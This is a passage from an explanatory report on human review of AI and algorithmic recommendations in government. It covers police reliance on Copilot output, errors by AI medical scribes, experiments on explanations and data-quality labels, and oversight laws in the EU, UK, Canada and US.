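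The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, adds that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. Some of the information in a letter the force sent to the advisory group on 10 October came from an AI search. So although the invented match came too late to influence the original ban, other AI material reached the group before it decided.

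Several people could have stopped these claims. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report, and some of its contents bypassed the unit that normally checks intelligence. The advisory group asked the police for a clearer explanation, but did not compare the reply with published accounts of what had happened in Amsterdam.

Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told the Home Affairs Committee in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and in January that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later. According to the committee, others in the force knew about Copilot by his second appearance, but nobody had told him. The committee criticised him for not looking into it himself after MPs had already asked. Cyprus Mail's *UK declares no confidence in police chief behind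 ban on Israeli fans* (2026) reported the home secretary's response two days after the letter.

Unlike the caseworkers in the trial, these officials could look things up, and they could have caught the error in a minute by checking a list of West Ham's past matches. Cooke blames confirmation bias, because the force had already formed a view of the Maccabi fans and overstated the evidence for it. The false claim fit that view, so officials saw no reason to check it.

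The person who typed the query knew that the answer came from Copilot, but once it was copied into a police report, the advisory group had no such warning and had reason to think that officers had verified it. Because the use of Copilot was unauthorised, people were also less likely to mention it. Unapproved tools are common elsewhere too. The Auditor General of Ontario found that Copilot Chat, the only generative AI website approved for provincial staff, accounted for 6% of their use of such sites between April and August 2025.

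In August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating five people, including Guildford. According to IOPC (2026), one staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog is also examining whether senior officers failed to check the report. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

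Officials have also missed invented references in work done under less time pressure. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report it wrote for Australia's employment department, after a university researcher, Christopher Rudge, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The same year, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø had to explain why a report on closing schools cited non-existent research. In both cases people outside the government body exposed the problem. Invented titles are among the easiest errors to find, because a search usually reveals them, whereas someone has to read a real publication to discover that it does not support the claim.

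### Notes of a conversation with a doctor

Some generated text can't be checked against a published source. For example, an AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and writes the medical note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of these tools for health workers. Most users are not civil servants, but public officials decided which tools were good enough.

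The agency gave every supplier in the competition the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario reported that all 20 approved tools made errors.

| Error in the notes | Tools, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented information or treatment steps, such as a blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Named a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
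| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

Two recordings are too few to show how often the tools make mistakes in ordinary use. If anything, the test probably made the tools look more accurate than they are, because the suppliers produced the notes out of the assessors' sight. The suppliers signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have processed each recording several times and submitted the best result.

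The errors had little effect on which suppliers won approval. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. The approved suppliers averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Suppliers needed 371 points overall but had no minimum score for accuracy, so one could have passed with a zero for the accuracy of its notes.

Doctors therefore had to find the mistakes. Official guidance told them to review every note, but the tools did not make them confirm that they had. The auditors recommended adding a confirmation step, giving accuracy more weight in future purchases, and setting a minimum accuracy score. If doctors are short of time, the purchasing changes would help patients more than the confirmation step, because a doctor can click to confirm a note without reading it.

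Doctors will probably catch some of these errors more easily than others. The wrong drug should stand out to a doctor who prescribed the right one ten minutes earlier. One tool added to its note that the doctor had found "no masses", although nobody in the recording had discussed any, and a tired reader may pass over such a routine sentence. Omissions are harder still to catch, because the doctor has to remember, for example, that the patient mentioned anxiety and notice that it is missing from the note. A colleague who was not in the room and opens the file a year later has only the note to go by, unless the clinic has kept the recording.

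## Which aids and training help officials find errors

If a clinic keeps the recording of a consultation, a later reader can check the note against it. Offices can help staff check other recommendations by showing how the software reached its answer, marking unreliable records, changing the order of the work or offering training. When researchers tested these aids, several made little difference and one made errors harder to see.

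### Showing how the software reached its answer

In theory, an explanation helps people spot a bad recommendation by showing them the bad reason behind it. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* by asking participants to grant or refuse 30 applications for asylum or residence permits, based on the work of the Dutch immigration service. Participants worked without advice, with a recommendation based on written rules that they could look up, or with a machine-learning recommendation that came with an estimate of its certainty but no reasons.

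The researchers could not recruit enough immigration officials, so they used students on master's courses aimed at government work. They counted international students as experienced because these students had applied for Dutch visas. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| | No advice | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.2 | 23.1 | 24.3 |
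| Experienced | 25.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| All | 23.2 | 24.7 | 25.8 |

Half of each system's recommendations were wrong, so copying them all would have led to 15 mistakes. Participants who could see the rules made 4.2 mistakes on average. Even if every mistake came from accepting a wrong recommendation, they rejected an average of at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong ones, or 72%. By the same calculation, participants using the machine learning system rejected at least 64%.

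The yes-or-no recommendations were right half the time, no better overall than a coin toss, so they probably did little to raise the scores. The rest of the screen may have helped more. Participants could use the rules to recall what the law required and the certainty estimates to judge which recommendations to doubt. Scores with the two systems differed by only about one case in 30, and the screens differed in more than the visible rules. Janssen and colleagues still have good reason to advise agencies with rule-based systems not to rush into replacing them with machine learning.

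Showing people how a model works can also do harm. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and predicted prices, but only some saw the model's formula, including how much it added for each bathroom.

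The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the flat had. The last flat in the first experiment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the predicted price was too high. Participants who saw the formula could see the cause of the error, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who saw only the predicted price (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

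The researchers suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, they added a line of text telling some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms, which almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The formula helped people predict the model's output, at least when it had only two factors. That is useful to an analyst looking for a faulty weight, but a caseworker has more use for a warning that a claimant is unlike the people the model usually assesses.

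### Making an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations often disappoint because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose software reports that there is a way through a maze. A person has to solve the maze to check this. If the software also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds, and has to solve the maze only if the path runs through a wall.

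Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one, as with some famously hard problems in computing. One such problem is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a suitable colouring may take an enormous number of attempts, but checking a finished one only requires confirming that the two points on each link have different colours.

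Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. They then looked at whether people working with the software did better than either the people or the software alone.

| Could people use the explanation to verify the answer? | Tests | Did people and software together beat both alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so with only recommendations and confidence scores |
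| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Most of the explanations that failed listed or highlighted the factors that had influenced the model. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, and there were only five successes. Their standard is also high, since an explanation could halve a caseworker's errors and still fail if the software alone did better.

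One of the five successes is a maze experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) used it to study when people make the effort to check the software's answers. They note that in earlier studies, when the software was wrong, people often did worse than they would have done without it.

The time each check takes matters because caseworkers have a fixed number of hours. Suppose a caseworker has two hours to review 40 flags, four of which are wrong. If she needs 12 minutes to investigate each flag from scratch, she can check ten and will find, on average, one of the four errors. If the screen shows the two conflicting entries side by side and links to the original documents, she may need only three minutes per flag, which would let her check all 40 and give her a good chance of finding all four errors.

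Officials can check an explanation more easily when it points to specific records. "The claim shows no wages for April, but this employer reported £640" identifies two records to open, whereas "income pattern contributed 34% to this flag" only describes the model. For generated answers, the equivalent is to show the exact passage of the rule. Fok and Weld found that explanations helped in some cases, including questions that a short extract from a trusted source could settle.

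Nobody can check a prediction about a child's future in this way, and Fok and Weld accept that for many such decisions no explanation will allow much verification.

### Labels on unreliable data

Officials don't have time to question every entry in a case, so it would help them to know which entries are less reliable. Since the 1990s researchers have tested labels that show how reliable each field in a database is. In *The impact of data quality information on decision making*, Chengalur-Smith, Ballou and Pazer (1999) gave participants no label, a label with two levels or a numerical label. When the options differed clearly, the labels changed which one participants preferred, and participants still tended to agree with one another.

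Fisher, Chengalur-Smith and Ballou (2003), in *The Impact of Experience and Time on the Use of Data Quality*, studied how experience and available time affected people's use of data quality labels, and found that professionals used them more than novices did. They still recommend labels for managers with no experience of the subject. These managers have the most to gain because their own work has not taught them which fields to distrust, but they may need help using the labels.

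Later experiments were less encouraging. Shanks (2001), in *The Impact of Data Quality Tagging on Decision Outcomes*, asked undergraduates to choose one of 100 flats from a database with an accuracy score for each field. The scores affected their choices when the software sorted flats by one field at a time, starting with the most important. The scores had no effect when the software added up points for all the fields, perhaps because this made it harder to see how much one inaccurate field mattered.

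In *The Impact of Data Quality Tags on Decision-Making Outcomes and Process*, Price and Shanks (2011) repeated the task with 62 postgraduates and better labels. A red, yellow or green light showed the accuracy of each field, and notes explained what the lights meant and where the ratings came from. The light for commuting time was red, but only two of the 33 people who saw the lights left that field out of their search because of the warning.

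Nearly all the others understood the light but thought commuting time too important to ignore. Some planned to check it when they visited the flat, and others assumed the figure would not be far wrong. When the software added up points, people with lights took about 50% longer to choose (p = 0.046), but their choices did not clearly change. In an office, this delay would leave officials less time to read letters and telephone claimants.

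Another 13 people thought aloud as they chose. Those with lights spent 29% of their time working out the task and deciding which fields to use, compared with 16% for those without. Two of them said several times that they should not rely on the commuting times, but relied on them anyway.

This may have been reasonable, since a rough figure can be better than none. The red light also covered the whole column, so it didn't show which flat had the wrong time. Similarly, an official whose screen marks every end date as doubtful can't tell from that warning which dates are wrong.

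Instructions make people more likely to use data quality labels. In *Ensuring Positive Impact of Data Quality Metadata*, Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2014) asked 135 students to rank cameras by features such as price, each weighted by importance. Some students also received labels showing how accurate each weight was, as a percentage, and a method for including this in the calculation. The labels and method changed their top choices, whatever their experience. On the harder of two tasks, however, students with little work experience agreed less with each other when they had labels. Only 52% chose their group's favourite camera, compared with 76% of those without labels.

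A changed choice shows that the students applied the method, but not that they chose a better camera. Most of these experiments have this weakness, because they measured whether labels changed decisions and how much people agreed. Moges, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2016) did measure accuracy in *Determining the use of data quality metadata (DQM) for decision making purposes*, and found that people who were aware of the data's quality made more accurate decisions. But using the labels also made them less efficient, so the study does not justify labelling everything.

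### What a useful label would say

A label on a single entry can help an official more than a warning about a whole field, especially if it shows what to open or whom to ask. Suppose a system has flagged Ruth, the invented claimant whose Carer's Allowance ended in March, though a clerk entered May. Her caseworker might see either of these sets of labels.

| Entry on the screen | Vague label | Useful label |
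|---|---|---|
| Carer's Allowance ended 31 May | Accuracy: medium | A clerk typed this from a message Ruth sent on 2 April. Open the message. |
| Linked to a Carer's Allowance file | Match: 94% | Names and National Insurance numbers agree, but the birth dates differ by one digit. Open both files. |
| Savings: £3,200 | Accuracy: high | Ruth declared this 14 months ago and nobody has confirmed it since. Ask her if it affects the award. |
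| Wages in April: none | Accuracy: high | No employer reported wages. Earnings from self-employment do not appear here. |

With the useful label on the first entry, a caseworker should be able to spot the mistake without any statistics, because Ruth could hardly have written on 2 April that a payment had stopped at the end of May. The last label would have helped HMRC's temporary staff, who had to judge what a missing payslip meant.

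These labels contain more text than a coloured light, and the extra text can distract people, as the pricing formula did. Price and Shanks report that the nine decision-makers they interviewed at work wanted labels they could understand at once. One would not trust a label unless it explained how somebody had arrived at it. An office could satisfy both wishes by labelling only the entries that the flag depends on. This would take modest extra work if the system already stores who made each entry, when, and from what document.

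In the flat and camera experiments, each rating covered a whole field or weight, so the results do not show how officials would respond to labels like Ruth's. An office could test this by adding such labels to a random half of its flagged cases, then rechecking a sample from each half.

### People who checked the marking by doing it again

Labels and explanations help only if officials know what they are supposed to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed 12 people who had experience of marking tests in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to look for errors in a language model's marking of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

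Most of the exam markers started by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results. They realised they could not finish, and some felt frustrated or useless. One knew the job was to oversee the AI but went back to marking out of habit, because the pages looked like the exams they used to mark.

When they thought it over, they suggested checking only answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and those from students who had narrowly failed. Some also liked checking whatever was easiest or most fun. One cared mainly about students whom the AI had marked too harshly, reasoning that a few extra marks did no harm.

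Re-marking an answer is a good check because it gives a judgement independent of the software's, but the participants made the mistake of trying to re-mark everything. A reviewer could mark ten random answers without seeing the AI's marks, to estimate roughly how often it is wrong, and then spend the remaining time on narrow fails. A reviewer who picks only the answers that look important or enjoyable learns nothing about the error rate in the rest.

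The participants then designed their own screens. Two of the four groups left out the option to accept or reject each mark, so that nobody would feel obliged to go through them all. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. Several participants wanted to see how certain the AI was, so that they could start where it was least certain.

Leaving out the "accept" button might save time, but an answer that somebody checked then looks the same as one nobody opened. A benefits office would need to tell them apart when a claimant appealed. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many wrong marks people found, so these designs are ideas to test.

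### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Asking officials for their own estimate before they see a recommendation can help keep their judgement independent. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people price all 12 flats before anyone mentioned a model or an expert. Participants who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments did, probably because they had noticed the unusual flats before the formula could distract them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the third experiment also gave participants less practice and showed the flats in a different order.

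Deciding before they saw the algorithm's score did little to help the child protection teams in Douglas County, who mostly looked for faults in any score that conflicted with their decision. This may be because a team that has decided not to investigate can change only by reversing its decision, whereas someone who has guessed a price can move a little towards the model's figure.

An office could avoid that problem by asking officials to write down facts instead of a decision. Before seeing the flag, Ruth's caseworker might note the date of her last message and what it said about Carer's Allowance. The caseworker would then have read the file without a decision to defend. This seems worth a trial, particularly where missed messages often cause errors.

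### Written reasons

Agencies often ask for a written reason only when an official rejects the recommendation. Sweden's employment service did this when caseworkers turned down job search assistance for a jobseeker, and the reasons later showed which overrides tended to turn out well. The reasons do not show whether writing them led to better decisions, because no comparable group of caseworkers could override without giving one.

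Requiring officials to give a reason only when they override a recommendation makes it quicker to agree than to disagree. A fairer rule would also require reasons for a random sample of acceptances, so that officials who follow a flag sometimes have to look for evidence too. The reason has to include something a supervisor can check, such as "the employer confirmed by telephone that she started on 6 May", rather than just "agree with the score".

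### Planted errors

An office can test whether staff catch errors by planting some. Managers might add a stranger's wages to a test file, see whether the caseworker notices, and stop the case before it affects anyone's payment. The test also needs correct recommendations that look odd, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

Tests with few planted errors can give misleading results. If a team catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 46% to 72%. A caseworker who catches three of five also scores 60%, but the interval runs from about 23% to 88%, which is far too wide to justify praising or disciplining anyone. Planted errors are therefore better for judging a process than a person.

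The number of planted errors also affects the result. Janssen and colleagues' participants received a wrong recommendation in half of their cases on average. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the same participants might have caught a smaller share in an office where one recommendation in 50 was wrong. Planting extra errors may therefore keep staff alert, but it could also make them doubt too many correct recommendations. An office that plants errors should track how often staff miss errors and how often they doubt correct recommendations, both before and after it starts.

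### What training could change

Training can teach officials about the subject, the software or how to check for errors. Subject knowledge made a large difference in the immigration experiment, where experienced students got 26.2 decisions right on average and the others 22.9. This gap was bigger than the one between the visible-rules and no-advice conditions.

Janssen and colleagues conclude that experience helps people detect wrong recommendations, but their figures do not show that it helps with this in particular. The experienced group led by 4.0 cases without advice, 3.0 with machine learning and 2.9 with visible rules. If experience had mainly helped people resist bad advice, the lead should have grown once half of the advice was bad. It may have shrunk partly because high scorers had less room to improve, but the simplest reading is that the experienced students knew more about immigration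 cases, with or without advice. They had also moved to another country to study, and may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their knowledge of immigration.

Practising only on ordinary cases can teach people to trust a model too much. Before the first pricing experiment, participants valued ten flats with the model's help and learned the true price each time. The model was better than people at pricing typical flats, so participants had good reason to trust it, but the practice did not prepare them for a flat with more bathrooms than bedrooms. A course for caseworkers should therefore include cases where the system fails and show which signs revealed the error.

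The Australian passport officers' results showed that time on the job does not replace such a course. The specialist examiners who outperformed them had long training, though some of the difference may arise because people who were already better at the task chose to become examiners. A brief introduction may not be enough either, since some staff in Douglas County still did not know what went into the score after three hours of training.

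Staff with different oversight roles also need different training. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations have to assign and train people for oversight, and they consider it an open question who is qualified. They distinguish between people who correct single outputs, people who follow a system's results over days or weeks, and people who check that it meets legal and contractual requirements. Earlier cases suggest what each group might learn and how to test it.

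| Role | What to learn | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | What the flag compares and where the original records are | Find a mistyped end date by opening the claimant's message |
| Analyst | How the base rate affects flags, and how to notice that the data have changed | Notice that a match now covers five years of travel instead of one |
| Compliance officer | What evidence of accuracy to demand from a supplier | Notice that a supplier tested face recognition on only 214 people |

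Tests like these are more informative than asking people how confident they feel. In the first pricing experiment, people who saw a simple formula said they had more confidence in the model than people who saw a complicated model without its formula, but they didn't follow it more closely. The California caseworkers likewise could not tell a good assistant from a bad one. Surveys in which civil servants rate their own AI skills have the same weakness, as do counts of how many have finished a course.

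None of these experiments trained one group of officials, left a similar group untrained and compared how many errors each caught. An agency could run such a trial with planted errors. If untrained staff caught 60% of them and trained staff caught 70%, the agency would need about 350 planted errors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could give ten errors to each of 35 trained and 35 untrained caseworkers, though in practice it would need somewhat more because one person's results on different errors tend to be alike. The agency should also count the correct recommendations that each group overturns, in case training merely makes people suspicious, and repeat the test six months later to see whether the benefit has lasted.

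## What the law requires of human review, and what reviewers need to do it

Agencies will rarely pay for a trial like that unless they have to. Many laws require a human to stay in charge of decisions, and some also require that person to be competent, but few specify how to check compliance.

### The AI Act's rules on staff and data

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and many that police, asylum officials and courts use. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it. A ministry that builds a system for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

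In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current wording of the four articles that matter most to reviewers in a marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The last column lists suggested ways for an inspector to test each duty.

| Article | What it requires | Who must do it | Applies from | Possible check |
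|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy | Provider and deployer | February 2025; current wording since 27 July 2026 | Ask what training and guidance the system's users received |
| 10, data governance | Data for building and testing the model that are relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Provider | 2 December 2027 | Compare a sample of records with the original documents |
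| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it | Mainly the provider | 2 December 2027 | Give typical users test cases with planted errors |
| 26, deployers' duties | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | Test the actual reviewers, and examine their caseloads and powers |

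Articles 10, 14 and 26 would have applied to these systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, delayed them. Systems already in service when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office could therefore keep using an unchanged model from 2025 for more than three years from now before these duties apply. The timetable in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the 2030 date but omits that it is for older systems, which could mislead an office about to buy a new one.

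The Omnibus also weakened Article 4. Organisations used to have to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Now they only have to support its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. A&O Shearman calls this an "obligation of means", a duty to make an effort rather than achieve a result. The European Union explains the change partly by the burden on smaller enterprises, which is a poor reason to relax the rule for a national tax authority. An inspector can still check whether the authority held a course, but cannot fault it because an employee who took the course reads "high risk" as "probably guilty".

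Article 26 will be more demanding because it concerns the particular people who oversee a high-risk system. But it does not define "necessary competence", and it sets no minimum time for each case because deployers remain free to organise their own resources.

Article 10 requires providers to consider why somebody first collected the data and what the data are supposed to measure. Asking those questions could have revealed that American caseworkers raised foster-care scores to secure higher payments. But Article 10 does not cover the record of the person whose case an official is deciding, so it would not apply to Ruth's mistyped end date. Article 26 requires deployers who control the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but it does not mention accuracy. Someone in Ruth's position in the EU would have to rely instead on data protection law, which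 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date.

The AI Act may not cover some tools at all. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. But the boundary is unclear because the Omnibus includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies.

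### How much human involvement counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to personal data, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

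Under European guidance cited in Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), an agency cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee approve every output, because oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Reviewers need the competence and authority to change the decision, and must weigh the recommendation along with all other relevant information.

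The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores and banks decided whether to lend. In this case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. If courts apply the same reasoning to governments, having an official sign the decision may not be enough to take a risk score outside Article 22.

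How often staff agree with the software could therefore become legal evidence, as with the very high agreement rate in Poland's labour offices. But a court would also need to know what staff decide without the software.

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. Departments can make most solely automated decisions if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

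The British Act does not list the skills a reviewer needs. A regulator could judge whether a reviewer's involvement was meaningful by looking at which records the reviewer opened, how long the case took, and how often a request for human intervention changed the result.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and sorts systems into four levels of impact. Green quotes the 2021 version, under which a human had to make the final decision at the two highest levels. Departments also had to train employees to review, explain and oversee the system, and had to check that its data were relevant, accurate and up to date. At the highest level, departments needed a way to verify that staff had completed the training. Completion is easy to audit, but someone can complete a course without learning to catch errors. The Treasury Board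 has since revised the directive but kept the four levels.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. For "high-impact" AI, it requires agencies to test and monitor the system, train its operators to interpret its output, provide human oversight, and offer a way to appeal. An auditor could ask for the test results and training records, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements in writing. The memorandum does not bind the states and counties that run many benefit programmes.

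People who claim those benefits have older protections. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on human oversight in American public benefits, explains that the constitutional right to due process generally entitles them to notice of a decision, the reasons for it and a hearing before a human officer. Some states add duties for particular tools. Colorado, for example, requires agencies that use facial recognition to ensure meaningful human review of decisions with legal effects.

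Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that agencies often fail to give adequate notice or reasons when an algorithm is involved. Hearing officers often defer to the algorithm, or cannot reach a different answer because the agency has replaced its earlier criteria with the algorithm's. On appeal, the hearing officer then depends on the algorithm just as the first official did. An auditor could check for this by asking what evidence hearing officers had besides the system's output, and how often they reached a different result.

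### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green studied 41 policy texts, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for meaningful human input. He argues that nearly all the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm.

Green's examples include London police who used live facial recognition and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites the racial gap in how American judges respond to risk scores. Green doubts that a right to human review after an automated decision protects many people. People have to know about the right and have the means to use it, and the decision may already have harmed them.

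Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems seem safe and shifts responsibility away from those who build and buy them. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in sentencing because judges had discretion over how to use them, although the Wisconsin court acknowledged that the tool it considered was imperfect. Allegheny County's human services department claimed that its child protection tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion. Green instead wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then have to approve its use.

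A defender of human review could reply that the fault often lies in what reviewers have to work with. Officials do better when they have independent information, as in Allegheny County, a case Green himself acknowledges. Removing human reviewers can also do more harm than keeping imperfect ones, as Robodebt suggests. Even a vague legal duty gives a caseworker or a union something to cite when asking for more time.

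The Swedish caseworkers and American bail judges support Green's argument, because they had real cases and real authority and still mostly did worse than the algorithm. The Allegheny screeners and HMRC's payroll check support the reply. Robodebt supports it only in part, because the department also changed how it calculated debts, and the officer it lost had telephoned employers, which is much more than approving what is on a screen. None of this evidence compares offices that have a legal duty of oversight with similar offices that don't, so it cannot show whether the laws themselves help.

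Green's claim that oversight lends legitimacy to bad systems is harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have bought without human review to rely on. Ontario's purchase of AI scribes fits his account, but the province might have given accuracy just as little weight even without doctors to check the notes.

Both sides have reason to want a pilot of human review. If reviewers have useful information that the system lacks, and time to use it, the pilot should show that they catch errors without adding more of their own. An agency that cannot show this has little basis for calling reviewers a safeguard.

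### Time, records and authority

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban propose working conditions that could help reviewers, based on earlier research and a workshop that included officials, advocates and benefit recipients. They did not test the proposals. They cite a paper by Green to support their claim that human oversight improves outcomes, but Green argues nearly the opposite. Many of the proposals are still sensible because they address reasons review fails.

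One such reason is lack of time. Suppose an office receives 1,000 flags a week, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking them all takes about 333 hours, which would require about 11 caseworkers with 30 hours a week each for the task. If the office has only six, they get less than 11 minutes per flag. If a manager then lowers the threshold and the number of flags rises by half, they get about seven minutes and have to check less carefully, even though nobody has told them to.

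Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend adding staff as the number of algorithmic decisions grows, and accounting for their cost before adopting a system. They expect this cost to offset some of the savings that made the system attractive. When an agency cannot review cases in time, they suggest it consider presuming that applicants qualify. That would protect people who urgently need money, but some applicants would be overpaid, and the agency would have to decide whether to recover money it had paid because of its own delay.

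Reviewers also need the original records. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to see, as far as possible, what a claimant entered and not just the system's interpretation of it. They want staff to be told about known bugs and common failures too. Staff must know how to read the records, as HMRC found with its temporary workers.

Reviewers may have only limited authority to change an algorithm's result. Suppose an algorithm recommends 20 hours of home care a week for a disabled man, and the assessor, who has visited him, thinks he needs 35. If the rules let her change the result by no more than 10%, she can approve at most 22 hours. The agency can still truthfully say that a human made the final decision. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask agencies to document such limits and make clear who is responsible for the result.

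If a system repeatedly makes the same error, such as underestimating the care that people with cerebral palsy need, frontline staff should not have to correct it one case at a time, even if they have full authority over each case. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say senior staff should fix the system, with technical advice from someone other than the supplier. They also want agencies to be able to return quickly to a process without the algorithm, but this may be impossible for an agency that has dismissed its experienced caseworkers.

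### Unequal blame

An official who has the time and authority to depart from a recommendation may still decide that it is not worth the trouble. Suppose supervisors check half of all departures but only 5% of agreements, and that mistakes of either kind bring the same blame. If *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, an employee who only wants to avoid blame will depart from it when:

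*p* × 0.05 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5

This is true only when *p* is above 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or 91%, so an employee who is 80% sure that a recommendation is wrong will follow it. If supervisors checked departures and agreements at the same rate, the employee would depart whenever *p* was above 50%. Having to justify only departures in writing would raise the threshold again.

In some jobs, one decision carries less risk of blame than the other, whatever the algorithm recommends. A child protection worker who closes a report may face an inquiry if the child later dies, but is much less likely to face one over an unnecessary visit. The worker therefore has a reason to ignore a low risk score and follow a high one.

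Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies not to reward speed, and to record when staff intervene, why, and who is affected. If the rate of overrides suddenly drops, they want senior staff to find out why. The system may have improved, or a new target may have made staff afraid to fall behind. Rechecking some accepted recommendations would help show which explanation is right.

### Why officials seldom learn about dismissed cases

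Suppose a caseworker receives 100 flags for possible overpayment, pursues 40 and dismisses 60. The claimants' documents show that 20 of the 40 flags were right, so she learns how well she chose the cases to pursue. Nobody asks for documents in the other 60, so if six of those claimants are being overpaid, their files look the same as the other 54. A colleague may discover one of the overpayments two years later but will have no particular reason to tell her.

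Complaints fill only part of this gap. People complain when an official wrongly stops their payments, but seldom when the payments wrongly continue. In child protection, a second report may reveal that staff should have investigated the first. If no second report comes, the child may be safe, or nobody may have noticed the harm.

Pursuing a case can also hide whether the recommendation was right. If a social worker visits a high-scoring family and arranges help that keeps the child safely at home, the removal that the score predicted never happens. The score then looks wrong, even though the child might have been removed without the visit.

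An office can learn how often it wrongly dismisses cases only by rechecking some of them. If it rechecks 50 a month, chosen at random, and finds that staff should have pursued five, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. If the error rate stays the same for a year, the 600 checks narrow the interval to about 8% to 13%. The caseworkers who dismissed the cases need to hear the results, ideally with the record that would have shown them the mistake.

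The office also has to keep a system's logs long enough to compare its predictions with the outcomes. The AI Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. A score like the one in Douglas County predicts what will happen over two years, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months could not make that comparison.

### What an algorithm register leaves out

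Some governments publish registers that describe the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register of an unnamed Dutch city. The paper focuses on Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare benefits to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. According to the register, Avola is a support tool and the caseworker has the final say.

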